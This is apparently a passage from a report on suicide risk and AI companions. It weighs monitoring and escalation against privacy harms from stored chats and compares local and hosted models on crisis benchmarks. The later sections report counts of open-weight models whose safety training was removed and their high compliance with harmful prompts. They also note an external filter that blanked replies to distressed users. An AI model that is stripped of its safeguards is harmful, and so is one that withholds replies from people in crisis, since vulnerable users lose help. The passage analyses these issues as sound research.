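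How much an alert helps also depends on who receives it. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) reports that schools turned to this software partly because they lacked money and staff. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the 2023 RAND study, told journalists that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention where there are too few counsellors. A companion's provider has even less control over what happens after an alert, since the recipient may be a friend with no training or a parent who is contributing to the crisis.

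Some responses did harm. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in a school chat, and her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Nobody can say how many of these admissions prevented a suicide, or how many frightened a child who was never in danger, without knowing what later happened to the students.

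### Crisis lines and emergency services without consent

When a companion gives a suicidal user a helpline number, any benefit depends on the helpline. In the United States, that is usually the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres that adopted its three-digit number in July 2022. From then until the end of 2024, 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide, compared with an expected 39,901, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*. HealthDay's *Launch of 988 lifeline tied to drop in suicides* (2026) names Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School as the lead researcher. The team calculated the expected number from the trend since 1999.

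In the ten states where answered calls rose most, suicide deaths fell by 18.2%, which makes a real effect more likely. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths among teens* (2026) notes that the researchers could not say for certain that the lifeline was the sole cause. Other things also changed in those years. The finding is still fairly encouraging evidence for referral, which a local companion can offer as easily as a hosted one. It is weaker evidence for escalation, because people call 988 by choice and the study can't separate the benefit of talking to a counsellor from the effect of the few calls that end with an ambulance or the police arriving.

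Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, counted those calls for Vibrant Emotional Health, the organisation that runs the network. Counsellors must contact emergency services as a last resort, when someone at imminent risk can't or won't take steps to stay safe, or when an attempt has already begun. At the main group of centres that reported figures for 2020 to 2023, they did so on 2.0% of nearly two million calls. The centres recorded 16,402 dispatches as involuntary, or about one in every 120 calls, and about the same number as voluntary. In another group of dispatches, equal to 8.4% of the calls from people at imminent risk, responders never found the caller. A companion's provider could easily have the same problem if it holds only an email address and a rough location.

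In 2007, one centre sent emergency services in response to 0.5% of calls and another in response to 8.5%. Their callers may have differed, but the counsellors probably also had different thresholds for sending help, even though they could hear callers and ask them questions. A reviewer reading a flagged chat cannot question the user.

Failing to intervene also carries risks. Drapeau describes a study by Mishara and colleagues, who listened in on calls in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in six of these cases. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellors started no rescue. The network wrote its rules on imminent risk in response. The case for sending help without consent is much stronger when someone has already begun an attempt than when they have only expressed a wish to die.

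Drapeau's figures count dispatches but don't include what happened to callers afterwards. *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024) draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had lived through mental health crises. Participants described police involvement, physical violence, forced hospitalisation and lasting distress. Nearly 90% had not wanted contact with emergency services, and 80% had not wanted to go to hospital, according to WFYI's *Emergency interventions, lack of consent raised as issues with 988* (2024). Trans Lifeline, an advocacy group that wants to end interventions without consent, helped fund the study. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part, so the study shows that such harm occurs but not how often. Leigh and colleagues asked the 988 lifeline and its federal funder for data on frequency and outcomes, largely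 without success.

*Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research linking police involvement in mental health crises to arrests, injuries and shootings. Weighing these harms against lives saved would require knowing how often welfare checks, in which officers visit someone to see whether they are safe, lead to each outcome. Officers sent because of a chat log may also know less than officers sent by a relative, who can tell them whether the person owns a gun or has been in a similar crisis before.

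### When hospitalisation makes things worse

The best causal evidence comes from a later stage, when a doctor decides whether to keep someone in hospital against their will. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy describe their study of Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, in *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, Liberty Street Economics.

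When someone arrives at an emergency department for this evaluation, the next available doctor takes the case, so which doctor a patient gets is close to random. Doctors near the lenient end hospitalised 64% of the patients they evaluated, while those near the strict end hospitalised 93%. The researchers could compare the patients of strict and lenient doctors much as if they had assigned them at random. Any difference in later outcomes comes from the patients whom one doctor would hospitalise and another would release. The researchers call these patients judgement calls and estimate that they make up about 43% of those evaluated.

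For these patients, hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months, raising it by 1.0 percentage point from a baseline of 1.1%. It also raised the risk of being charged with a violent crime by 2.6 points, from a baseline of 3.3%. The patients' earnings fell, and those who had never used a homeless shelter became more likely to start using one. The researchers found no significant improvement in whether patients took their medication or went to outpatient care. They conclude that for these patients, the harm from disruption outweighed the benefit of treatment.

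The result comes from a single county and does not cover people whom nearly every doctor would hospitalise, who may well benefit from it. Every patient in the study had already reached a hospital, so it can't show whether the alert or visit that brought them there helped. But it is evidence against the common assumption that intervening is always the safe choice when in doubt. A provider that lowers its threshold for intervening will mostly add doubtful cases, and some of those people could end up at a hospital, where admitting them would be a judgement call.

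A message to a friend is a much milder step than a police visit, so the Pittsburgh results provide little evidence about its effects. OpenAI's Trusted Contact is closer to the alerts that schools send to parents and counsellors, for which nobody has good outcome data either.

### Whether people say less when someone may be watching

Monitoring can only catch what people write. Suppose a provider would reach most of its suicidal users, but one in five of them stops mentioning suicide because someone might read it. Those users lose the intervention as well as the helpline number and whatever comfort the chatbot would have offered. If the most frightened users are the first to stop, the loss is out of proportion to their number.

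*It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 experiment by Lucas, Gratch, King and Morency, compared virtual interviewers that participants believed were automated with ones they believed a person was controlling. It found, in the words of its subtitle, that "Virtual humans increase willingness to disclose". Because the comparison was between participants' beliefs, the design can show that the thought of a human listener makes people hold back. Liao and colleagues cite the experiment among the reasons why people in distress turn to AI.

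A hosted companion falls somewhere between the two conditions because software writes the replies, but a person may read the conversation later. Many users probably don't think about that reader until something reminds them, such as a warning that the provider may notify a contact. A laboratory interview also can't show how someone behaves after months with a companion, or when the listener could send the police. Fear of consequences might deter people more than the presence of a listener does.

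Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults for the Pew Charitable Trusts, in which 41% worried that calling 988 would bring law enforcement and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. Emergency services are involved in about 2% of calls, far less often than these worries would suggest. The poll didn't measure how many people in a crisis decided not to call, but it suggests that a companion's provider could deter users even if it almost never contacted anyone.

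Some students change what they write when they know their school is monitoring them. One student in Oklahoma told Bryan and Lurye that after learning about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The counsellor in Vancouver who valued the alerts also said that students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. For a companion user, an obvious workaround is to switch to a local model. Without a comparison group, these individual accounts from schools can't show how common the reaction is.

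Monitoring can also give someone a way to ask for help. In a school district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to communicate with staff, knowing they would read the messages. Some users of a hosted companion may likewise half hope that somebody will notice their messages, which nobody else would see if the companion ran locally.

Some people confide in AI despite doubts about privacy. In the Elon University survey, users who had told an AI things they kept from other people outnumbered those who had much trust in its privacy. However, the survey can't show what users withheld from the AI, and suicidal thoughts may be the first thing they withhold.

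An experiment with a real AI companion could help answer more of this. Researchers could tell one group of users that staff may read their chats and alert someone, tell another that their chats never leave the device, and compare what the two groups disclose. To learn which arrangement is safer, they would also have to follow the users long enough to see who got help. Suicide is so rare that even a very large trial might record too few deaths to show which is safer.

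## What can happen to conversations stored by a provider

A user may withhold things from a hosted companion for fear that someone will intervene. Users also have reason to be cautious because the conversation usually stays on the provider's servers, and it may still exist after the crisis has passed and even after the company has closed. An employee, a buyer, a court, a hacker or an advertiser can gain access to it.

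### The records that monitoring creates

A hosted companion would store chats even without monitoring, because it can't remember the user without them. Character.AI keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Monitoring adds records about the user. When a classifier flags a message about suicide, the provider will usually save the score and put the chat in a queue for review. The reviewer records a decision and perhaps the reasons. If the provider then tells a contact or the police, it can no longer delete the information they hold.

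Providers need many of these records to spot patterns across conversations, to see what led to a ban when a user appeals it, and to recognise a banned user who opens a new account by comparing it with the old one. Software could score each message and then discard both the message and the score, but the provider would then be unable to do any of these things.

A stored score can do harm by itself because it marks someone as possibly suicidal or violent, and whoever obtains it later may not know that most such flags can be false alarms. A user who deletes a chat may not know that a score exists or whether the provider deleted it too.

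Employees who have access to private material for legitimate work can misuse that access. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that an employee of Ring, which makes home security cameras, had watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women. A companion's provider can reduce this risk by limiting who may open a chat and logging each time someone does.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

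Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts, and allows it to sell what it owns. Lawsuits from at least seven families, who blamed the chatbots for suicides or mental health harms, hastened the company's decline, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The service still had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it.

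Disney made the opening bid for part of Character Technologies' assets, offering $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The licence excluded user data. On 14 November the company named an opening bidder for the rest, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed the day before. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of the company's liabilities. Character Technologies wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge accepted the bid only on condition that the company name it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

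For that price, which came to less than 50 cents per US account, the buyer would get the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' data. The data included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the data also included IP addresses, location-related metadata and the internal risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. The company had created those scores by monitoring its users.

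In 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). A year later, the company still held their earlier conversations.

Character.ai's sale contract with Smirks and Pangs gave users little protection. According to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the company made promises in the 60-page agreement about user consent, age checks and minors, but all of them would lapse when the sale closed. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after closing. The sale also depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without anyone's further consent and freeing the buyer from liability for past conversations.

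The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the company from selling chats that users had written as minors or that contained sensitive data. They asked the court to exclude at least those chats from any sale. On 30 November Jeff Jackson, the attorney general of North Carolina, said the data included "records of children's sexual exploitation and users' mental health crises". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which quotes Jackson's press release, notes that this is the states' description and not a court finding.

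The states were also concerned about safety because the limits on minors were voluntary and a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They therefore wanted a buyer to keep the safeguards but not receive the sensitive chats. These aims partly conflict, because a new owner without the old chats and risk scores would have to work out again which users might be in danger.

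### How bankruptcy law treats a privacy promise

Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of personal data only if the company had told customers that it would not transfer the data to unaffiliated parties, and that policy was still in force on the day it filed for bankruptcy. The company may then sell the data in a way that is consistent with the policy, but any other sale needs the court's approval after a hearing. The court must first have a consumer privacy ombudsman appointed, an independent expert who advises on what customers would lose and how to limit the loss. It must also consider whether anyone has shown that the sale would break other laws.

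A company that promised its users strict confidentiality faces more obstacles to selling their data than one that reserved the right to do so. Character Technologies argued on 27 October that its policy permitted the transfer and that it therefore needed no ombudsman, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous". The company had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer, and the Trustee wanted to know what earlier versions had told users about a sale. A version from August 2025 already said the company "may disclose certain information" in a sale, so the July update may not have changed much. But because the law focuses on the policy in force when a company files for bankruptcy, a failing company has a reason to weaken its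 promises before it files.

Few users are likely to have read that clause. Smalley reports that the Trustee told the court the chatbot promised confidentiality to users who asked.

It is also unclear how well the law covers the chats themselves. The Code's definition of personal data lists contact details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and other information that would identify someone or let others contact them. It does not list disclosures about suicide, although a long chat may well reveal who wrote it.

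Rijo (2026) reports in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman* that 39 states and the District of Columbia backed the Trustee's request for an ombudsman on 29 October. The next day, the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. Nguyen (2026) announced for Oregon's Department of Justice in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the court had later ordered the appointment. The Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson on 18 November. An ombudsman can recommend conditions, but the judge decides, and the appointment didn't settle whether the policy allowed the sale.

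### The auction and what it left open

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and "other valuable consideration", the company said on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale still needs the court's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it at the end of the month.

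The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer and says that user information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This benefits users, whose companions would otherwise forget them. But a buyer can keep the service running and also use the chats for something else. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America had warned the court that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the chats. The company's announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but doesn't list any limits on what it may do with the chats.

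The announcement says that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, a significant change made after the states had objected. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, had called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". That is an overstatement if regulators can get minors' accounts removed from a sale, but it took dozens of regulators to do so, and the sale still includes adults' chats.

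The exclusion may also miss many chats that children wrote. A 19-year-old who confided in a character at 15 no longer has an under-18 account, and a child who gave a false age may never have had one. The states' objection covered chats written by minors, whatever the user's age today.

Removing the chats would still leave the models trained on them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, notes that Character.AI trains its models on users' conversations, and that others can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. The states also asked the court to exclude models trained on the sensitive data, citing earlier cases in which the FTC ordered companies to destroy algorithms built from improperly obtained data. One was the 2022 case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over its children's app Kurbo. Without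 the models, Smirks and Pangs might have no working product.

Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that users should at least have to opt in before a seller passes on their data. What happens to the data would then depend much less on the wording of a policy, but users who ignored the request to opt in could lose their companion's memory.

### When a court stops a provider from deleting

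A provider's deletion policy normally limits how long it keeps a conversation, but a court can suspend that policy. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright. They wanted evidence of users getting ChatGPT to reproduce their articles, and argued that those users might delete the chats.

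The order covered most consumer accounts and required OpenAI to keep deleted chats, which it normally removes from its systems within 30 days. If someone deleted a conversation about suicide in June, OpenAI had to keep it because of a dispute over newspaper articles, even though the user would have expected it to be gone by the end of July. One user tried to intervene in the case to protect their privacy, but the court refused.

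The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement, but OpenAI kept the chats it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI objected that almost none of the conversations were related to the case. To protect users' privacy, the judges relied on the removal of names and on a court order limiting who could see the sample. Both measures reduce the risk, but Saubestre warns that detailed chats can identify someone even without a name.

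Police can also obtain chats with a warrant. American courts generally recognise a privilege for what a patient tells a licensed psychotherapist, which can keep those conversations out of evidence. Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged in July 2025 that no such protection existed for people who talk to ChatGPT as they would to a therapist.

If a companion runs locally, the provider has no chats to preserve or hand over. The user still has them, and a court can order the user to produce them or let the police search the device. But the user will usually know about the demand and can contest it, and no single order can reach millions of people at once.

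### A breach at a companion company

In September 2024 a hacker took data from Muah.AI, a website offering "AI girlfriends". Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their data has leaked, counted 1.9 million email addresses in the stolen data. The addresses appeared alongside the instructions users had written to create their companions. Many of these instructions were sexual, and some described the sexual abuse of children.

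Email addresses often contain names, so the leak connected private fantasies to identifiable people. Users cannot change a leaked fantasy as they could a leaked password, and no privacy policy or court can make it private again. The leak exposed intimate material that deserved protection, but it also exposed evidence that some users wanted abusive material, which a safety team should have found.

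With local companions, a hacker would have to break into users' devices individually or compromise the app that many users had installed. A phone may well be less secure than a good company's servers, but breaking into one exposes only one user. The breach of Muah.AI exposed nearly two million accounts.

### BetterHelp and advertising

BetterHelp sells online therapy with human counsellors. In 2023 the FTC accused it of sharing customers' data with Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising after promising to keep their health information private. According to the complaint, BetterHelp uploaded more than seven million email addresses to Facebook in 2017 and 2018, and Facebook matched more than four million of them to its users. BetterHelp could then advertise to these people and to others like them. The company agreed to pay $7.8 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and the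 FTC's order banned it from sharing health data for advertising.

The FTC accused BetterHelp of revealing the sensitive fact that people had sought therapy, sometimes together with their answers to an intake questionnaire, but not of sharing what they told their therapists. A local companion app could similarly reveal that someone uses it if its publisher included an advertising tracker, even if every conversation stayed on the phone.

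The case against BetterHelp, like the bankruptcy rule, depended on what the company had promised. Character Technologies told the bankruptcy court that it does not share chat content for advertising. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, PPC Land noted that this statement covers only sharing, so the company could still use chats itself to choose advertisements.

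### What local processing prevents, and what else could

Running the model on the user's device prevents most of these harms because the provider never has the conversation. A hosted service could partly protect against several of them in other ways.

| Risk | If the chats stay on the device | What a hosted service or the law could do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read chats without good reason | Staff have nothing to read | Restrict access and log each use |
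| The company sells the chats | It can sell only other data, such as email addresses | Delete old chats; require users' consent to a sale |
| A court orders the provider to keep chats | The provider has none; a court can still order the user to hand them over | Store less to begin with; extend legal privilege |
| A hacker copies the database | The hacker must attack users' devices or the app | Delete old chats; encrypt them with a key that only the user holds |
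| The company shares data with advertisers | An app can still report who uses it | Ban the sharing |

Deletion protects companion users less than it protects people who use a chatbot for occasional tasks. If someone has talked to a companion at a steady rate for three years, a provider that deleted everything after 30 days would expose less than 3% of the conversation in a breach, but the companion couldn't remember anything older. If the provider kept a summary instead, it might list the user's diagnosis, affairs and fears in a form that is easier to search than the chats. Storing the memory on the user's device while the model runs on a server would avoid much of this, but the provider would still receive each new message and whatever memories the model needed to answer it.

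Legal limits on how providers use stored conversations can protect users while letting the companion remember them, but these limits depend on enforcement, which can be slow. The FTC's order against BetterHelp came years after the uploads. Laws against selling chats also don't stop hackers from stealing them.

A provider has more reason to keep safety records than ordinary chats. Deleting risk scores after a few weeks would make a user's slow deterioration over several months harder to see. If the provider kept a score but deleted the chat behind it, neither the user nor a later reviewer could show that the score was wrong.

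Families also use stored chats to find out what happened. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The evidence for such a claim is largely in the messages. If the companion had run on his phone, the only copy of those messages might have been there, and he could have deleted it.

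## How a companion runs on the user's own device and which safeguards remain

A phone that holds the only copy of a conversation must also generate the companion's replies. It needs enough memory for a language model, enough speed to keep up with the user, and a way to retrieve what the user said last month. A finished app comes with all of this, while someone who assembles their own companion has to choose each part.

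### The parts of a local companion

The largest part is the open-weight model, a file of billions of numbers, called parameters, that its developer set during training. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known model families. Many people download them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and anyone can post an altered copy.

The original model is often too large for a home device, so users tend to choose a compressed copy. This compression, called quantization, rounds each parameter to fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16. Sokhansanj (2025) writes in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that quantization speeds up a model and can make it less accurate, but usually leaves it good enough for practical use.

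A separate program, such as the free llama.cpp or Ollama, loads and runs the model. The user types into a chat window, which may be part of that program or part of another, such as SillyTavern.

The character description is ordinary text that the program puts before the conversation each time the model writes a reply. It might give the companion a name, a past and a way of speaking. It can also change how safely the model behaves. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models playing a persona were at first more likely than the same models without one to follow harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. As the conversations went on, the models with a persona refused more of the harmful requests and behaved more like the models without one.

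The model's parameters don't change as the user talks, so the model keeps no record of the conversation. The program has to send it the recent conversation with every new message. When the conversation grows too long to send in full, the program needs a memory store, a file of old messages or summaries. If the user writes "my sister called again", the program searches the file for passages about the sister and adds the best matches to what it sends. If the search misses a message from March in which the user said they had stopped taking their medication, the model will reply as if they had never mentioned it.

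### What phones and home computers can run

The memory that a model's parameters need is easy to work out:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits each, 8 billion parameters need 4 billion bytes, or 4 GB. Real files are somewhat larger because they keep some parameters at higher precision and store extra numbers for undoing the rounding.

The model also needs working memory, which grows with the conversation. Models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and store some numbers for every token so far. Llama 3.1 8B stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers in each of 32 layers, at 2 bytes per number, or 131,072 bytes per token. A conversation of 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 English words, adds about 1.1 GB. One of 32,768 tokens adds 4.3 GB, more than the compressed model. Someone who exchanges 6,000 words a day with a companion would fill the 1.1 GB in one day, so a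 companion on a phone relies heavily on its memory store.

The last column below leaves room for a moderately long conversation, the operating system and a few other programs, so it is approximate.

| Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Device that can run the 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | Phone with 8 GB of memory |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Phone with 12 GB, or an ordinary laptop with 16 GB |
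| 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB | Laptop with 16 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | Computer with 32 GB, or a graphics card with 24 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Computer with 64 GB |

In late 2026, a mid-range phone can run a model of about 3 billion parameters and an expensive one can run 8 billion. Some published requirements are too low. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AI is from the devil* that 2 GB of memory and 5 GB of storage are enough for a decent chatbot using Llama 3.1 8B. The file would fit in the storage, but only half of it would fit in memory, so the computer would have to keep reading the rest from the much slower disk.

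Memory speed also limits which models are practical. To write one token, a device must read all of a standard model's parameters from memory. A phone that reads 60 GB a second can therefore write at most 15 tokens a second with a 4 GB model, or about 11 words, which is faster than most people read. With a 16 GB model, a computer that reads at the same rate could write fewer than 4 tokens a second. Graphics cards and Apple's recent computers read memory much faster, so people who want larger models buy them.

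### Which safeguards come with the model

An unmodified open-weight model keeps the behaviour that its developer trained into it. Even without an internet connection, it may express concern, encourage the user to talk to someone, give a helpline number that it learned in training and refuse to describe methods of suicide. But the training is imperfect. Sokhansanj gave five unmodified models 50 prompts, most of them simple requests for something harmful, and on average the models complied with 19.2%.

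A downloaded model doesn't include the safeguards that the provider runs outside it. No server scores the messages, no reviewer reads them, and no parent or trusted contact gets a notice. A ban from a hosted service doesn't affect a model that the user has already downloaded. Most download pages don't check age, so a fourteen-year-old can usually get the file as easily as an adult. The memory store contains the information needed to detect that someone has been getting worse for weeks, but detecting it requires a separate program on the device.

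A provider's filter can leave a distressed user without a reply, so running a companion without one is not always worse. For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) sent 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians, to 25 models three times each. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 162 of its 2,154 attempts. They traced the empty replies to a filter outside the model but couldn't tell whether Anthropic or the service connecting them to the model ran it. The filter blanked 34.2% of attempts when the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% when the user described suicidal thoughts. A model on the user's own computer would have answered the agitated user, but the answer might not have been good.

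### Modified models and their downloads

Anyone with the right skills can remove the safety training from an open-weight model and publish the result for others to download. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the technical defences against this as immature.

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face in September 2025 and found 8,608 repositories, or model pages, whose names or descriptions suggested such a change. More than half used a file format designed for consumer hardware, and the most common size was about 8 billion parameters. Together, the models had at least 43.1 million downloads, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count probably includes some companion models that were changed in style but kept most of their safety training.

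Sokhansanj gave 20 of the modified models the same 50 prompts, and they complied with 80.0% on average. Smaller models were sometimes as compliant as much larger ones. Because the prompts covered subjects such as fraud, discrimination and disinformation, the result doesn't show how the models would answer someone who wants to die, and a model that refuses nothing might still respond to that person with concern.

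*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a newer count by the security company 10a Labs, found 3,471 original modified models published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops, made up 41% of the entries. A language model sorted the search results and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement, so the totals are approximate. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and identified about 11,000 models. The three counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

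10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended a modified model. Only 76 were for sexual role-play and 16 for sexual storytelling, and these attracted little attention from other GitHub users. However, 37% of the applications were general chatbots, and a user could turn any of them into a companion by adding a character description.

### How small models reply to people in crisis

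Most tests of how chatbots respond to people in crisis cover models far too large to run on a phone. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent exception. In this benchmark, a language model played 200 people in conversations of up to 20 turns. Of these people, 160 faced risks from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, often several at once, and the other 40 faced none of these. GPT-4o graded the replies using a scoring guide developed with clinicians. On 151 transcripts that clinicians had also rated, GPT-4o agreed with their consensus on 94.2% of items.

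The "combined-risk" score, out of 100, covers the model's clinical judgement and how well it explores the danger. The researchers ran each model with a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant and, in most cases, again with a longer one describing a warm source of emotional support.

| Model | Parameters | Score, plain instruction | Score, supportive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 H-Micro | 3 billion | 52.4 | 70.3 |
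| Granite 4.1 8B | 8 billion | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 84.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | Hosted | 81.9 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hosted | 96.1 | 94.2 |

The 3-billion-parameter model, which fits most easily on a phone, had the lowest score of all 125 configurations. The 8-billion-parameter models scored much better, about level with Grok 4.3 at its default setting. A user who moves from a hosted companion to a local one may therefore lose a lot or very little, depending on both models.

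The models differed most in how well they found out what they needed to know about the risk. Their scores on this ranged from 22.1 to 93.1, while almost all of them scored near 100 on clinical judgement. A weak model can sound kind but fail to ask the question that would show how urgent the situation is.

The supportive instruction raised the smallest model's score by 18 points, so the publisher of a finished app might improve its model's score considerably by writing its instructions carefully. But the same instruction lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 3 points, so publishers would have to test it with their own model. Neither instruction described a character, such as a girlfriend or a vampire. In the test by Liao and colleagues, companion apps produced 1.6 to 4.8 times as many harmful behaviours as general assistants, depending on the simulated user and the stage of the crisis. A small model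 playing a character could well score lower than it does in the table.

The copy on a phone is probably also compressed, whereas Vowels and colleagues tested the models as hosting companies served them. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that compression generally makes models less safe, but that the decline isn't steady. In some cases, moderate compression to 4 bits has left a model as trustworthy as before or even more so. A publisher would need to test the compressed file too, because the full model's score may not apply to it.

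DistressBench tested no model small enough to run on most phones, but among the models it did test, larger ones did not always score higher. The score is the share of the clinicians' weighted criteria that a reply met. The median model scored 71.4% and the best 88.4%. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B came third with 80.6%, and a model of that size needs about 15 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, which a good home computer can provide. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model four times as large, scored 63.7%. Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, came last with 41.2% and often failed to detect that the user was describing a crisis.

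Part of this gap may come from reply length, since longer replies tended to score higher and Maverick's were the shortest. Even so, the result raises concern about the 8-billion-parameter models. In K-Bench, Maverick scored 81.3 with the plain instruction, close to Qwen3-8B and Granite 4.1 8B. If those two resemble Maverick in other ways, they might also do badly on DistressBench, but Rein and colleagues didn't test them.

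Even among conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, 35.3% lacked at least one of the resources or safety steps that the clinicians had asked for. Most of those conversations still pointed the user to some kind of human help.

There is much less evidence on models that hobbyists have altered for role-play. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested one, Sao10k Euryale, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Euryale improved the situation in only about 26% of simulated crises at the first four levels of severity. At the fifth and most extreme level, where every scenario concerned homicide, it made the situation worse 86.5% of the time. Most of the other three models also did badly at that level, so the results from the first four levels are more informative about Euryale itself.

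Larger models and hosted models also tended to do better in older tests. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) found that larger models were generally better at recognising crises and that the three hosted systems it tested beat all the open ones. Training a model specifically for mental health doesn't necessarily overcome this disadvantage. In *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), such models were worse than GPT-4o-mini, a cheap general model, at identifying a crisis and deciding when to escalate it.

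### How many people use local companions

Nobody knows how many people have a local companion. As WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* explains, open-weight models run without the internet and their developers can't see what people ask them. Surveys about companions rarely help. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 20.2% of its respondents had used an AI companion at least once, but its examples were hosted services such as Replika, and it reported no separate figure for local companions.

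Zufferey and colleagues asked 1,993 English speakers on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, about running a chatbot locally. Six percent said they used only a local chatbot. Another 86% used hosted services, and 36% of those said they also ran a local one. Together, these answers would mean that 37% of all respondents ran a chatbot locally, which is hard to believe. In South Africa, 60% reported using both kinds.

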